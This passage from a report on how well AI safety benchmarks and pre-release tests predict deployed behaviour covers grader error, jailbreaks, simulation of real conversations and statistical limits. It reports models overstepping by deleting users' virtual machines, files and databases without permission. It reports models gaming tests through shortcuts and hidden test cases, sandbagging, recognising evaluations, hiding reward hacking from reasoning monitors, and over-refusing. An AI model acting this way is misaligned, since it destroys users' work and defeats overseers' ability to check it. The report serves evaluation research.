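These mistakes matter most for systems that are already fairly safe, because false alarms can outnumber real failures. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 5% of acceptable answers and misses 10% of unacceptable ones. A chatbot that gives unacceptable answers to 1% of prompts would score 5.9%, including 5 points of false alarms. A reference model with a true rate of 2% would score 6.7%. The chatbot fails half as often as the reference and should be rated "Very Good", but its score is 0.87 times the reference score, so it is rated "Good".

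Ghosh and colleagues tuned AILuminate's graders to miss as few unacceptable answers as possible, and they acknowledge that this produces many false alarms. They argue that the effect on grades is limited because the reference score has the same bias. The shared bias keeps the false alarms from making every system look terrible, but as the example shows, it can still hide a real difference. If the graders wrongly flag more than about 0.1% of acceptable answers, even a perfectly safe system would probably not be graded "Excellent". No system had earned that grade when MLCommons published its jailbreak results.

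### Scores that track ability

A safety benchmark may largely measure how capable a model is. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. They called their paper *Safetywashing* because a developer could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* followed this up in September 2026 with a study of 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. In one of the clearest cases, models' rankings on the accuracy score of BBQ, a bias benchmark, resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ consists of questions about stories. Some stories contain the answer, and for others the right response is that there isn't enough information. A model that reads carefully can do well on both kinds, even if it treats groups unfairly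 elsewhere.

Safety benchmarks on the same subject often ranked models quite differently. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject. When two benchmarks agree only weakly, a good result on one can't replace testing on the other. Weak agreement doesn't prove that either benchmark is bad, since two tests of bias may measure different kinds of bias.

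A model can also appear safe because it lacks ability. In a pilot test that combined pictures with text, MLCommons found that some open models were "safe by accident" because they misunderstood the harmful request. A more capable version of such a model might understand the request and comply.

The simplest way to do well on a refusal test is to refuse everything. A medical chatbot that did this would never recommend a fatal dose, but it also wouldn't tell a parent the right dose. AILuminate treats refusals as acceptable answers, but to discourage cheating, MLCommons can exclude developers who tune a system to refuse questions about the benchmark's topics.

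Some benchmarks measure over-refusal directly by counting how often a model refuses harmless requests, but their results can vary widely. Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite a study in which the same model's refusal rate ranged from 13% to 58%, depending on the benchmark.

### Familiar prompts and easy tests

Public benchmark prompts can end up in the text that developers use to train new models. A model may then learn the expected responses to those prompts without becoming safer in general. Suppose a model would comply with 20% of new harmful requests but has learned to refuse half of the benchmark prompts. It would comply with only 10% of the benchmark prompts, half its rate on new requests.

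Reusing old material increases this risk. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found that 42.6% of the language-model benchmarks it reviewed took data from earlier benchmarks. Yu and colleagues found that 89% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed used a fixed set of data. These figures show how many benchmarks are vulnerable to the problem, but not how much it inflates scores.

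AILuminate's secret prompts reduce the risk but don't remove it, because MLCommons tests some systems through the developers' servers, where the developers could record the prompts.

A benchmark also becomes less useful when nearly every model passes. According to Stanford HAI, most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, which averages five tests. HELM Safety can still identify a very bad model, but it may not separate the good ones. The ForbiddenQuestions grader has the opposite problem, since it marks almost every answer as unsafe.

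One remedy is to make the test harder with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. MLCommons tested 39 systems with and without common jailbreaks, such as role-playing and encoded text. The average safety score was 19.8 percentage points lower with jailbreaks, according to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*. The same grader scored both sets of answers, so a change of grader can't explain the drop.

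Stanford HAI says that safety performance dropped for every model, although four of the 39 systems kept their grade. Twenty-nine fell by one grade and six by two, and none did better than "Good" under attack. MLCommons didn't name the systems, so the results are a general warning to buyers but don't help them choose a product.

Even these attacks understate what a determined person could do, because they don't adapt to the system. In an early study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval adjusted its prompts based on the model's responses. The prompts' success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds.

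### What an average hides

An overall score can hide a severe weakness in one area. Suppose a benchmark has 12 categories of equal size and uses the grade cut-offs from the jailbreak test. A chatbot that helped with 92% of requests about weapons of mass destruction but failed on no other prompts would have an overall failure rate of 7.7% and receive a grade of "Very Good". AILuminate also publishes a grade for each category, which would reveal the problem only to readers who check those grades.

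An average also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues illustrate this by multiplying the share of test prompts that Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, did not refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Their published results for the last two categories don't match their inputs, so the final column here recalculates them:

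| Type of request | Refused in the test | Share of real requests | Expected harmful requests not refused, per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The model was about seven times as likely to comply with a request for sexual content as with one about self-harm. After adjusting for how common each type of request is, the ratio is about 800 to one. This estimate holds only if real requests are as easy to refuse as those in the test, which they may not be.

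The severity of harm matters as well as its frequency, since 11 bad answers about self-harm could do more damage than 9,000 erotic stories. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those include a good reason for their severity scale.

Whether a safety benchmark should account for how many people use a model depends on the decision it informs. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark about American teenagers' mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard in 12.5% of cases. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A health ministry would care about that difference, while a school choosing between the two products would care more about how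 often each one falls below the standard.

A single score can also hide differences between languages. MLCommons wrote AILuminate's original prompts and grading rules in American English and followed American norms. By 2026 its safety test also covered French and Chinese, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Translating the prompts isn't enough, because insults and threats depend on local culture. MLCommons therefore asked Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write 2,000 Hindi prompts about hate and sex crimes with the help of social workers, psychologists and journalists.

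Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian reasoning test when the questions were in a regional dialect. That test didn't measure safety, but a chatbot that misunderstands a dialect could easily miss a hint that someone is suicidal.

### Two reviews of benchmark quality

These weaknesses are common. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers published at six major conferences between 2018 and 2024 for new language model benchmarks. They narrowed the set to 2,189 papers using keywords, then to 522 using a language model. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 and assessed how well each benchmark's tasks, scoring and claims matched the property it was supposed to measure.

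About 78% of the papers defined that property, but almost half of the definitions, such as that of "harmlessness", were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12% of cases, the researchers chose their questions only because the data were easy to get, and in another 27% this was part of the reason. Choosing questions this way can distort the results. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so it doesn't show how a model handles harder ones.

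Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. In the others, readers can't easily tell whether a two-point lead is real or due to chance. Of all the papers, 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, which is the extent to which a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure.

The percentages are approximate. When two experts assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Only 8% of the benchmarks were about alignment, so the review is better evidence about language-model testing in general than about safety.

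Bean and colleagues mostly assessed what researchers did to justify their benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) goes too far when it concludes from this review that many benchmarks are "largely useless", because a test that nobody has validated may still work. But a buyer has no good reason to assume that it does.

The review by Yu and colleagues deals with safety benchmarks alone. It found that:

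- 170 of the 210 benchmarks (81%) test only for known risks with prepared prompts, while 33 search for new forms of known risks and just two look for entirely unforeseen ones;
- 79% mainly report a pass or fail rate;
- 68% test single exchanges instead of longer conversations;
- only 34% state clearly which risks they leave out.

The researchers classified the benchmarks by hand, so they describe these counts as indicative. The first finding matters most for a deployment decision, because a prepared list can confirm that a developer has fixed a known problem with the medical chatbot but is unlikely to reveal a new one. For example, it would probably miss the chatbot confusing two medicines with similar names after an update.

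### What benchmarks do well

The strongest argument for benchmarks is that anyone with access can repeat them. If a team of experts spends a week attacking a chatbot, the result depends on who is on the team. A benchmark gives every system the same prompts and grader, so others can check the result. However, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a test can produce the same score every time and still miss much of what it is supposed to measure.

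Benchmarks are particularly useful for regression testing, or running the same test before and after a change to see whether anything got worse. If an update raises the medical chatbot's failure rate from 2% to 6%, the operator has good reason to delay it, even if neither figure matches the failure rate with real patients. Both runs use the same prompts and grader, so flaws in these are less likely to explain the difference. OpenAI made this kind of comparison between two versions of GPT-5, using conversations about self-harm.

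Benchmarks can also identify clearly unsafe models. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's experiment, Gemma 2 was among the three safest models under every combination of prompts and graders tested. Two models that other people had modified to remove their refusals were always among the four least safe. A benchmark is therefore a reasonable first screen for a hospital choosing among 20 models, although it may not be able to rank the final two.

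An AILuminate grade applies only to the system tested. MLCommons requires developers who advertise a grade to keep the same model, instructions and safety features. A hospital that adds its own instructions to a chatbot has an untested system and should run the benchmark again. AILuminate doesn't check whether medical advice is correct, so the hospital could also test the chatbot on its patients' real questions and ask pharmacists to grade the answers.

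### What developers publish

The *AI Index Report 2026* shows gaps in the published results of seven prominent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on nine safety and responsibility benchmarks. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had published results on more than two of them, and only GPT-5.2 had a result for StrongREJECT.

There is little sign that this has improved, at least for fairness. In September 2026, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* found that BBQ's accuracy score was often the only measure of bias in recent commercial releases. If that score mainly reflects reasoning ability, these releases contain almost no public evidence about bias.

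Developers can fairly reply that their internal tests go well beyond what they publish, and Stanford HAI acknowledges this internal testing. These tests may suit a particular product better than a public benchmark does, and keeping the prompts secret stops future models from learning them.

A benchmark can keep its prompts secret and still publish its methods and scores, as AILuminate does. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend that developers publish the grader, its instructions and the threshold for an unsafe answer, along with evidence that the grader is accurate. They also want developers to list every testing method they considered, because a company could otherwise try several graders and report only the most flattering result.

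According to Khan and Hadfield-Menell, rules such as Article 55 of the EU AI Act call for evaluations but often don't specify what makes an evaluation valid for a particular claim. A developer therefore has considerable freedom to choose the prompts, grader and threshold behind its own safety claims.

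## Do evaluation results predict how a system behaves once deployed?

Some evaluations predict how a system behaves once deployed, but ordinary benchmarks do so poorly. The best results so far come from tests built from real conversations, which have usually predicted whether a type of bad behaviour would become more or less common in the next model. They are less accurate about how common it will be. Hardly anyone has checked whether a test predicts actual harm.

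### How to check a test's predictions

To study predictive validity, researchers score several systems before release, measure how much harm each one does per use afterwards, and compare the scores with the harm rates.

Suppose three medical chatbots take two safety tests, and a health agency later counts the people who take a harmful dose on each chatbot's advice. In this invented example, all the figures are per 100,000 test questions or real conversations about doses:

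| Chatbot | Failures on test 1 | Failures on test 2 | Harmful doses after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4,000 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 8,000 | 2 | 4 |

Test 1 ranks the chatbots correctly, so it would help a hospital choose between them, but it overstates the harm 2,000-fold. Test 2 estimates the harm much more accurately, but a hospital that relied on it would choose chatbot B even though A is safer.

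Comparisons between real products are seldom this clean. Because chatbot C scored badly on test 1, its developer might have a pharmacist check every answer. C could then do the least harm of the three, and the test would look useless even though it had prevented injuries. Developers also hold back their worst systems, which leaves researchers with a narrow range of products to compare. And a chatbot that attracts sicker users may do more harm than another whose answers are equally good.

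Studies that complete all three steps for general-purpose AI are very rare, mainly because harm per use is hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release often fail to predict real-world behaviour. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes the same problem in offices, where tasks tend to be more complex and varied than test tasks. Most of the evidence covers only part of the comparison. Some researchers start from recorded harm and ask whether tests could have caught it, while others compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use.

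### 1,331 incidents involving children

For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which an AI system harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AI Incident Database. After a pilot round, two researchers labelled each incident independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They identified one main failure for each incident, the one that led most directly to the harm.

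| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, designed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behaviour, such as errors and false statements | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

In one incident, weapons-detection software at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. A benchmark could have measured how often the software raises false alarms, but it would not have shown that the school had no one check an alarm before armed police responded.

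A 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations with a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues point out that every message in such a relationship can comply with a safety policy while the conversations as a whole make a child dependent on the chatbot. A test that grades one answer at a time would miss this dependence.

The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. Jiao and colleagues didn't run benchmarks on any of these systems or look up their scores, so they can't show that systems that passed benchmarks later caused harm. Tests can also catch some of the failures that Jiao and colleagues attribute to deployment. For example, a *Washington Post* journalist tested Snap's My AI chatbot and found that it discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

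The percentages are also uncertain. The two researchers agreed only moderately about the main failure in a sample of 150 incidents (0.67 out of 1), and the paper treats these results as provisional. The OECD monitor, which supplied 86% of the incidents, often lists the same event more than once. But if the labels are roughly right, most of these incidents would still have happened with a model that made no mistakes.

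### The same chatbots with and without users

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at the University of Oxford that compared how chatbots performed alone with how they performed when people used them. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems, drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

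The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine. They also gave the same problems directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People given a chatbot did no better than the control group on either task. Some left out important symptoms, and others received a correct suggestion but didn't use it in their final answer. A hospital that saw only the 94.9% figure would have expected the chatbot to help patients a lot.

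The researchers also replaced the people with software that simulated patients. The simulated patients did not predict the failures of the real people, so a developer can't fix the problem just by adding a simulated user to a test.

The participants were acting out a situation, and a patient who was really ill and frightened might behave differently. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) all date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety test report released with the model, shows scores on a health benchmark for clinical uses rising from 46.2 for GPT-5 to 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But that benchmark grades the chatbot's answers, not what patients do with them. Researchers would need to repeat the Oxford trial with current models to find out whether the gap has closed.

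The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. This finding confirms that the problem exists outside experiments, but it does not show how often patients acted on a bad answer.

### Other differences between tests and real use

Test conversations can differ from real ones in length as well as in their users. Over a long conversation, a chatbot may gradually begin to agree with a user's delusion. Some developers now test for this. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran long conversations about mental health with simulated users who responded to what the model said, and counted a violation in any of the model's replies. But even a long test conversation is short compared with months of use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that tests of immediate success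 miss slower effects, such as people relying too much on AI or losing their own skills.

Tools and permissions matter too, since an agent with full access to a computer may run a bad command before anyone notices. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that benchmark scores reflect quirks of the test environment as well as the agent's ability. It recommends also giving agents long, messy real-world tasks. These trials are harder to repeat and, as the paper acknowledges, easy to dismiss as unscientific, but they can give early warning of abilities that a benchmark misses.

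Developers also change their products after testing them. In one study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores barely changed. A hospital that asked its supplier for a friendlier chatbot could therefore get a less reliable one with nearly the same scores. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

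Attackers look for weaknesses that tests don't cover. Researchers have defeated safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol against instructions hidden in material the model reads while working for a user. The model resisted all the known attacks through connected apps, but only 91% of a stronger set through search results and other tools. OpenAI continues to search for new attacks after release.

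Testers sometimes don't get a model to do its best. A model given poor instructions or little time to think may fail at a dangerous task that a determined criminal could get it to complete, so OpenAI now reports some results at several levels of reasoning effort. Models have also deliberately underperformed in experiments, which researchers call sandbagging.

Even when a model tries hard, testers may disagree about what counts as success. The non-profit METR measures how long a task an AI system can complete by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol often found shortcuts to the right answer, such as looking up hidden test cases. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the model's result was 11.3 hours if METR counted these shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. An employer could not tell from either figure how much ordinary work the model could finish.

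Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI, for example, chooses difficult prompts and runs its main safety benchmarks without the filters that protect actual users.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives a checklist, covering several of these problems, for judging whether a finding is likely to hold outside the test. The test conditions should resemble real use, and the findings should hold across several models and variations of the set-up. Testers should try more than one way of prompting, without artificially raising or lowering the model's performance. They should also check whether the model recognises the test if that could change the result.

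### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly detect that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this could cause evaluators to miss dangerous abilities before release.

A model that behaves more safely when it recognises a test could fail much more often in deployment than in evaluation. Suppose a model recognises 60% of test prompts as tests and answers those safely, but gives a dangerous answer to 10% of the rest. Its measured failure rate is 4%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate with real users is 9.5%, more than twice as high.

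If a model often recognises that it is being tested, that removes one reason to trust the results, particularly for tests of honesty or obedience, where a model that can identify the test's purpose can easily produce the right answer. It doesn't prove the results are wrong, because recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour.

The 2026 paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compared traditional tests with real conversations on how often OpenAI's models showed awareness of being tested. The rates in traditional tests did not match those in real conversations, but a test that replayed real conversations came close. Making a test more realistic therefore appears to help it predict behavior in deployment.

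Researchers usually detect awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so they can miss awareness that the model doesn't write down. OpenAI tests whether models can control this reasoning by, for example, asking them to avoid certain words in it. When the reasoning was about 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

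Other developers' models may be better at controlling their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong forum posts, notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at this. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test for this ability did not exist yet.

### Google's mistaken penalty

A mistake at Google shows how a model's written reasoning can improve while its behaviour gets worse. Developers train models by rewarding good results, and models sometimes learn to get the reward without doing the task. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for such shortcuts to the model's written reasoning.

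The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

The model had learned to talk less about cheating, but it was cheating more. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with the signs, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

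In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the most likely reason it stopped mentioning them in the other run. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

Training a system on any measure can raise its score without improving the behaviour the measure is meant to track. If a developer trained a medical chatbot to pass AILuminate's check for disclaimers, its score would rise even if the doses it recommended were as dangerous as before. A test is more likely to predict real behaviour if the developer has kept it out of training and it checks the outcome directly, such as whether the dose is safe.

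### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make a test resemble real use by building it from records of real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one such method, called deployment simulation. The company takes past conversations between users and an older model, removes the last reply and has the new model write its own. Another AI system then labels the new replies for violations, such as harassment or false claims to have finished a task. Because the company samples ordinary conversations instead of choosing difficult ones, the share of bad replies estimates how often users will see them.

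This method comes closest to a true study of predictive validity, because OpenAI could compare its forecasts with what the model did after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for types of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports that standard tests did so 54% of the time, close to chance, and that the research used 1.3 million conversations.

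The evidence for the simulation's advantage comes from few cases. Among the types of misbehaviour that changed substantially, its estimates were closer to the truth than the previous model's actual rates in eight of 11 cases. They were also closer than estimates from difficult prompts in all four cases where OpenAI could compare the two. Developers don't know before release which types will change substantially, so they can't assume that a new forecast has a 92% chance of being right.

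The simulation is less accurate about frequency. *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that its estimates are off by an average factor of 1.75. If the true rate were 10 bad replies per 100,000, a typical forecast might be about 6 or 18. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one, but the error could easily hide a 50% increase in the rate.

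OpenAI used the method again before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. It forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its rules on harassment. It expected rule-breaking sexual content to rise from 0.05% of replies with GPT-5.5 to 0.07%, and bad replies about mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient statistical threshold, under which about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to change by chance. It also didn't correct for checking many categories, so these small changes may be partly noise.

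The company also reports a median error of 1.2 times for these categories, compared with 1.75, from simulating GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations. This lower figure measures how realistic the simulation is, not how well it forecasts a new model. OpenAI couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method.

Replaying conversations has other limits. The user's messages were replies to the old model, so the simulation can't show how people will respond to the new one. For example, if the new model is more persuasive, the effect might appear only several messages later. People may also start using a more capable model for different tasks. And the simulation measures bad replies, so the developer still doesn't know how many of them lead to harm.

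#### Who can run such tests

Privacy limits both what the developer can test and who can check the results. OpenAI uses only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it excludes conversations with images or audio. People who discuss suicide or illness may be more likely to refuse permission. If so, the simulation would under-represent the conversations where mistakes matter most.

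Outside researchers generally can't see these private conversations, so OpenAI tried the method on 100,000 public ones from WildChat. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, according to *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding*, but the method still identified the better of two models more often than chance. An independent group could use this approach to check a developer's general claims, but not to detect a small change.

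With its patients' permission, a hospital could test a chatbot on real questions from past calls to its telephone nurses.

### The warning about GPT-5.6 Sol

In one case, a simulation revealed a problem shortly before users ran into it. OpenAI simulated its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent. Simulating an agent is harder than replaying a chat because an agent changes files and runs programs, so another model had to imitate the computer's responses. When OpenAI asked a model to tell simulated sessions from real ones, it chose wrongly 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the imitation were perfect.

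OpenAI graded misbehaviour by severity. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. When OpenAI's staff began using the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted files. It later admitted that some unsaved work might be gone.

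OpenAI warned in the preview version of its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. *GPT-5.6 Sol Is Deleting Production Data* (2026), a post by the software vendor Hyrax, dates the warning to 26 June and the launch to 9 July.

Within a week of the launch, developers reported deleted files and databases. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one case in which the agent cleared a database by running destructive tests, and another in which the investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on a Mac. The OECD's monitor now lists the deletions as an incident, titled *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*.

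Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes an explanation by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux. OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" and found that the deletions happened most often when users had given the agent full access to their computer and turned off the protections that normally confine it. The agent would try to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that identifies the user's home folder, and then delete the real home folder by mistake.

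OpenAI had warned about this kind of failure. The system card mentions carelessness with destructive actions and advises people to supervise the agent during long tasks. A company that took this seriously could have kept the protections on and backed up its files. But OpenAI did not identify the specific mistake with the home folder or say how often outside users would lose data. Nobody has published the number of sessions in which users gave the agent full access, so we still can't tell whether OpenAI was right that such behaviour is rare.

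OpenAI's standard test for destructive actions gave much less warning. It measures whether a model can finish a task without overwriting the user's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and matched it on the combined measure, which also requires completing the task. The simulation probably gave more warning because it used the long, untidy tasks that staff give the agent, while the standard test checks for one kind of damage.

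A single success could be luck, since a method that issues many warnings will sometimes be right. To judge the method, we would need a list of all its warnings, including false alarms, and of the failures it missed. OpenAI also cautions that results from its own staff's work don't directly measure safety for outside users, who work differently.

### Reviewing conversations after release

Developers can also look for failures that no test predicted by having AI systems read real conversations. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. A model looks for conversations in which the user becomes more upset or frustrated, then assesses whether ChatGPT did something wrong. It groups similar problems so that staff can see patterns.

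One user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the request was ambiguous. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted entire rows, without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user lost all the data. Another user waited for hours because ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background and deliver the result later, which it couldn't do. That promise might have passed a benchmark that graded only the first reply, since the problem becomes obvious only when nothing arrives.

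Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's rules for its models. They are a good place to look for violations, but most of them may still contain none. If 1% of other conversations broke the rules, about 2% of these would. The method also detected known differences between models, such as GPT-5's less friendly tone compared with GPT-4o's, without anyone specifying what to look for.

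Starting from unhappy users misses harms that users don't notice during the conversation. Someone may be delighted with flattering but terrible advice, and a patient who gets a confident, wrong dose from the medical chatbot may fall ill only after closing the app. The reviewing model can also make mistakes, although newer models agreed more closely with human experts about how serious a problem was.

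As with the simulation, OpenAI reviews conversations only when users' settings allow it, and outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The review also comes too late to help the people in those conversations. But OpenAI can add the failures it finds to the tests for the next model, so those tests will cover some problems nobody had thought to test for.

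## How much risk can a clean test record or an absence of reports rule out?

A test with no failures rules out failure rates above about three divided by the number of independent trials. After 10,000 such trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which could mean thousands of failures a day for a popular chatbot. Most real tests rule out less, because their trials overlap or don't resemble actual use. An absence of incident reports usually rules out even less, because much harm goes unreported.

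### The rule of three

If a chatbot gives dangerous answers to a share p of questions, the probability that it answers n independent questions safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, a test of 1,000 questions will produce no dangerous answers about 37% of the time, so a clean result is weak evidence that p is below 0.1%.

The usual limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

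(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

**upper bound on p ≈ 3/n**

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, because that also depends on what we knew before the test. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

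In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. After 60 operations without a complication, a surgeon can rule out only complication rates above 5%.

For the medical chatbot, 10,000 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.03%. At 100 million comparable conversations a day, that rate would mean 30,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't show that. Showing that a failure rate is at most one in a billion takes about three billion clean runs, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026).

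Public safety benchmarks are much smaller. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, cannot rule out a failure rate of up to 0.57%. A model that failed on one prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of a clean result on AdvBench and a 73% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts.

### 275 million miles without a death

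The best-known use of this calculation is for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe. Dividing 3 by the human rate gives about 275 million miles without a death, the figure in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

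Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before release. It can take hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what developers want to show. More common harms take fewer miles to test. Injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so by the simplest calculation, fewer than four million injury-free miles would rule out an injury rate above that of human drivers. The Waymo studies described earlier could therefore compare crashes and injuries long before anyone could compare deaths.

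Self-driving cars now cover these distances in ordinary service, an estimated 187 million miles across the industry in 2025. But this evidence arrived after companies had put the cars on public roads, and it combines data from several companies and many software versions. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by Derek Jones (2025), quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who notes that the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Strictly, a major software update restarts the count of miles. A chatbot developer that replaces its model every few months has the same problem.

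### When 10,000 trials are worth 100

The rule of three applies to independent trials, so repeating a question may tell a tester less than asking a new one. One tester might ask the medical chatbot 10,000 different questions, while another writes 100 questions and asks each 100 times. If the chatbot always gets the same 2% of patients' questions wrong, perhaps those about liquid medicines for children, the first tester will almost certainly find the problem. The second has a 13% chance of writing no question of that kind and missing the problem, however often the questions are repeated. If the repeats add nothing, the second tester has 100 trials and can rule out only failure rates above 3%.

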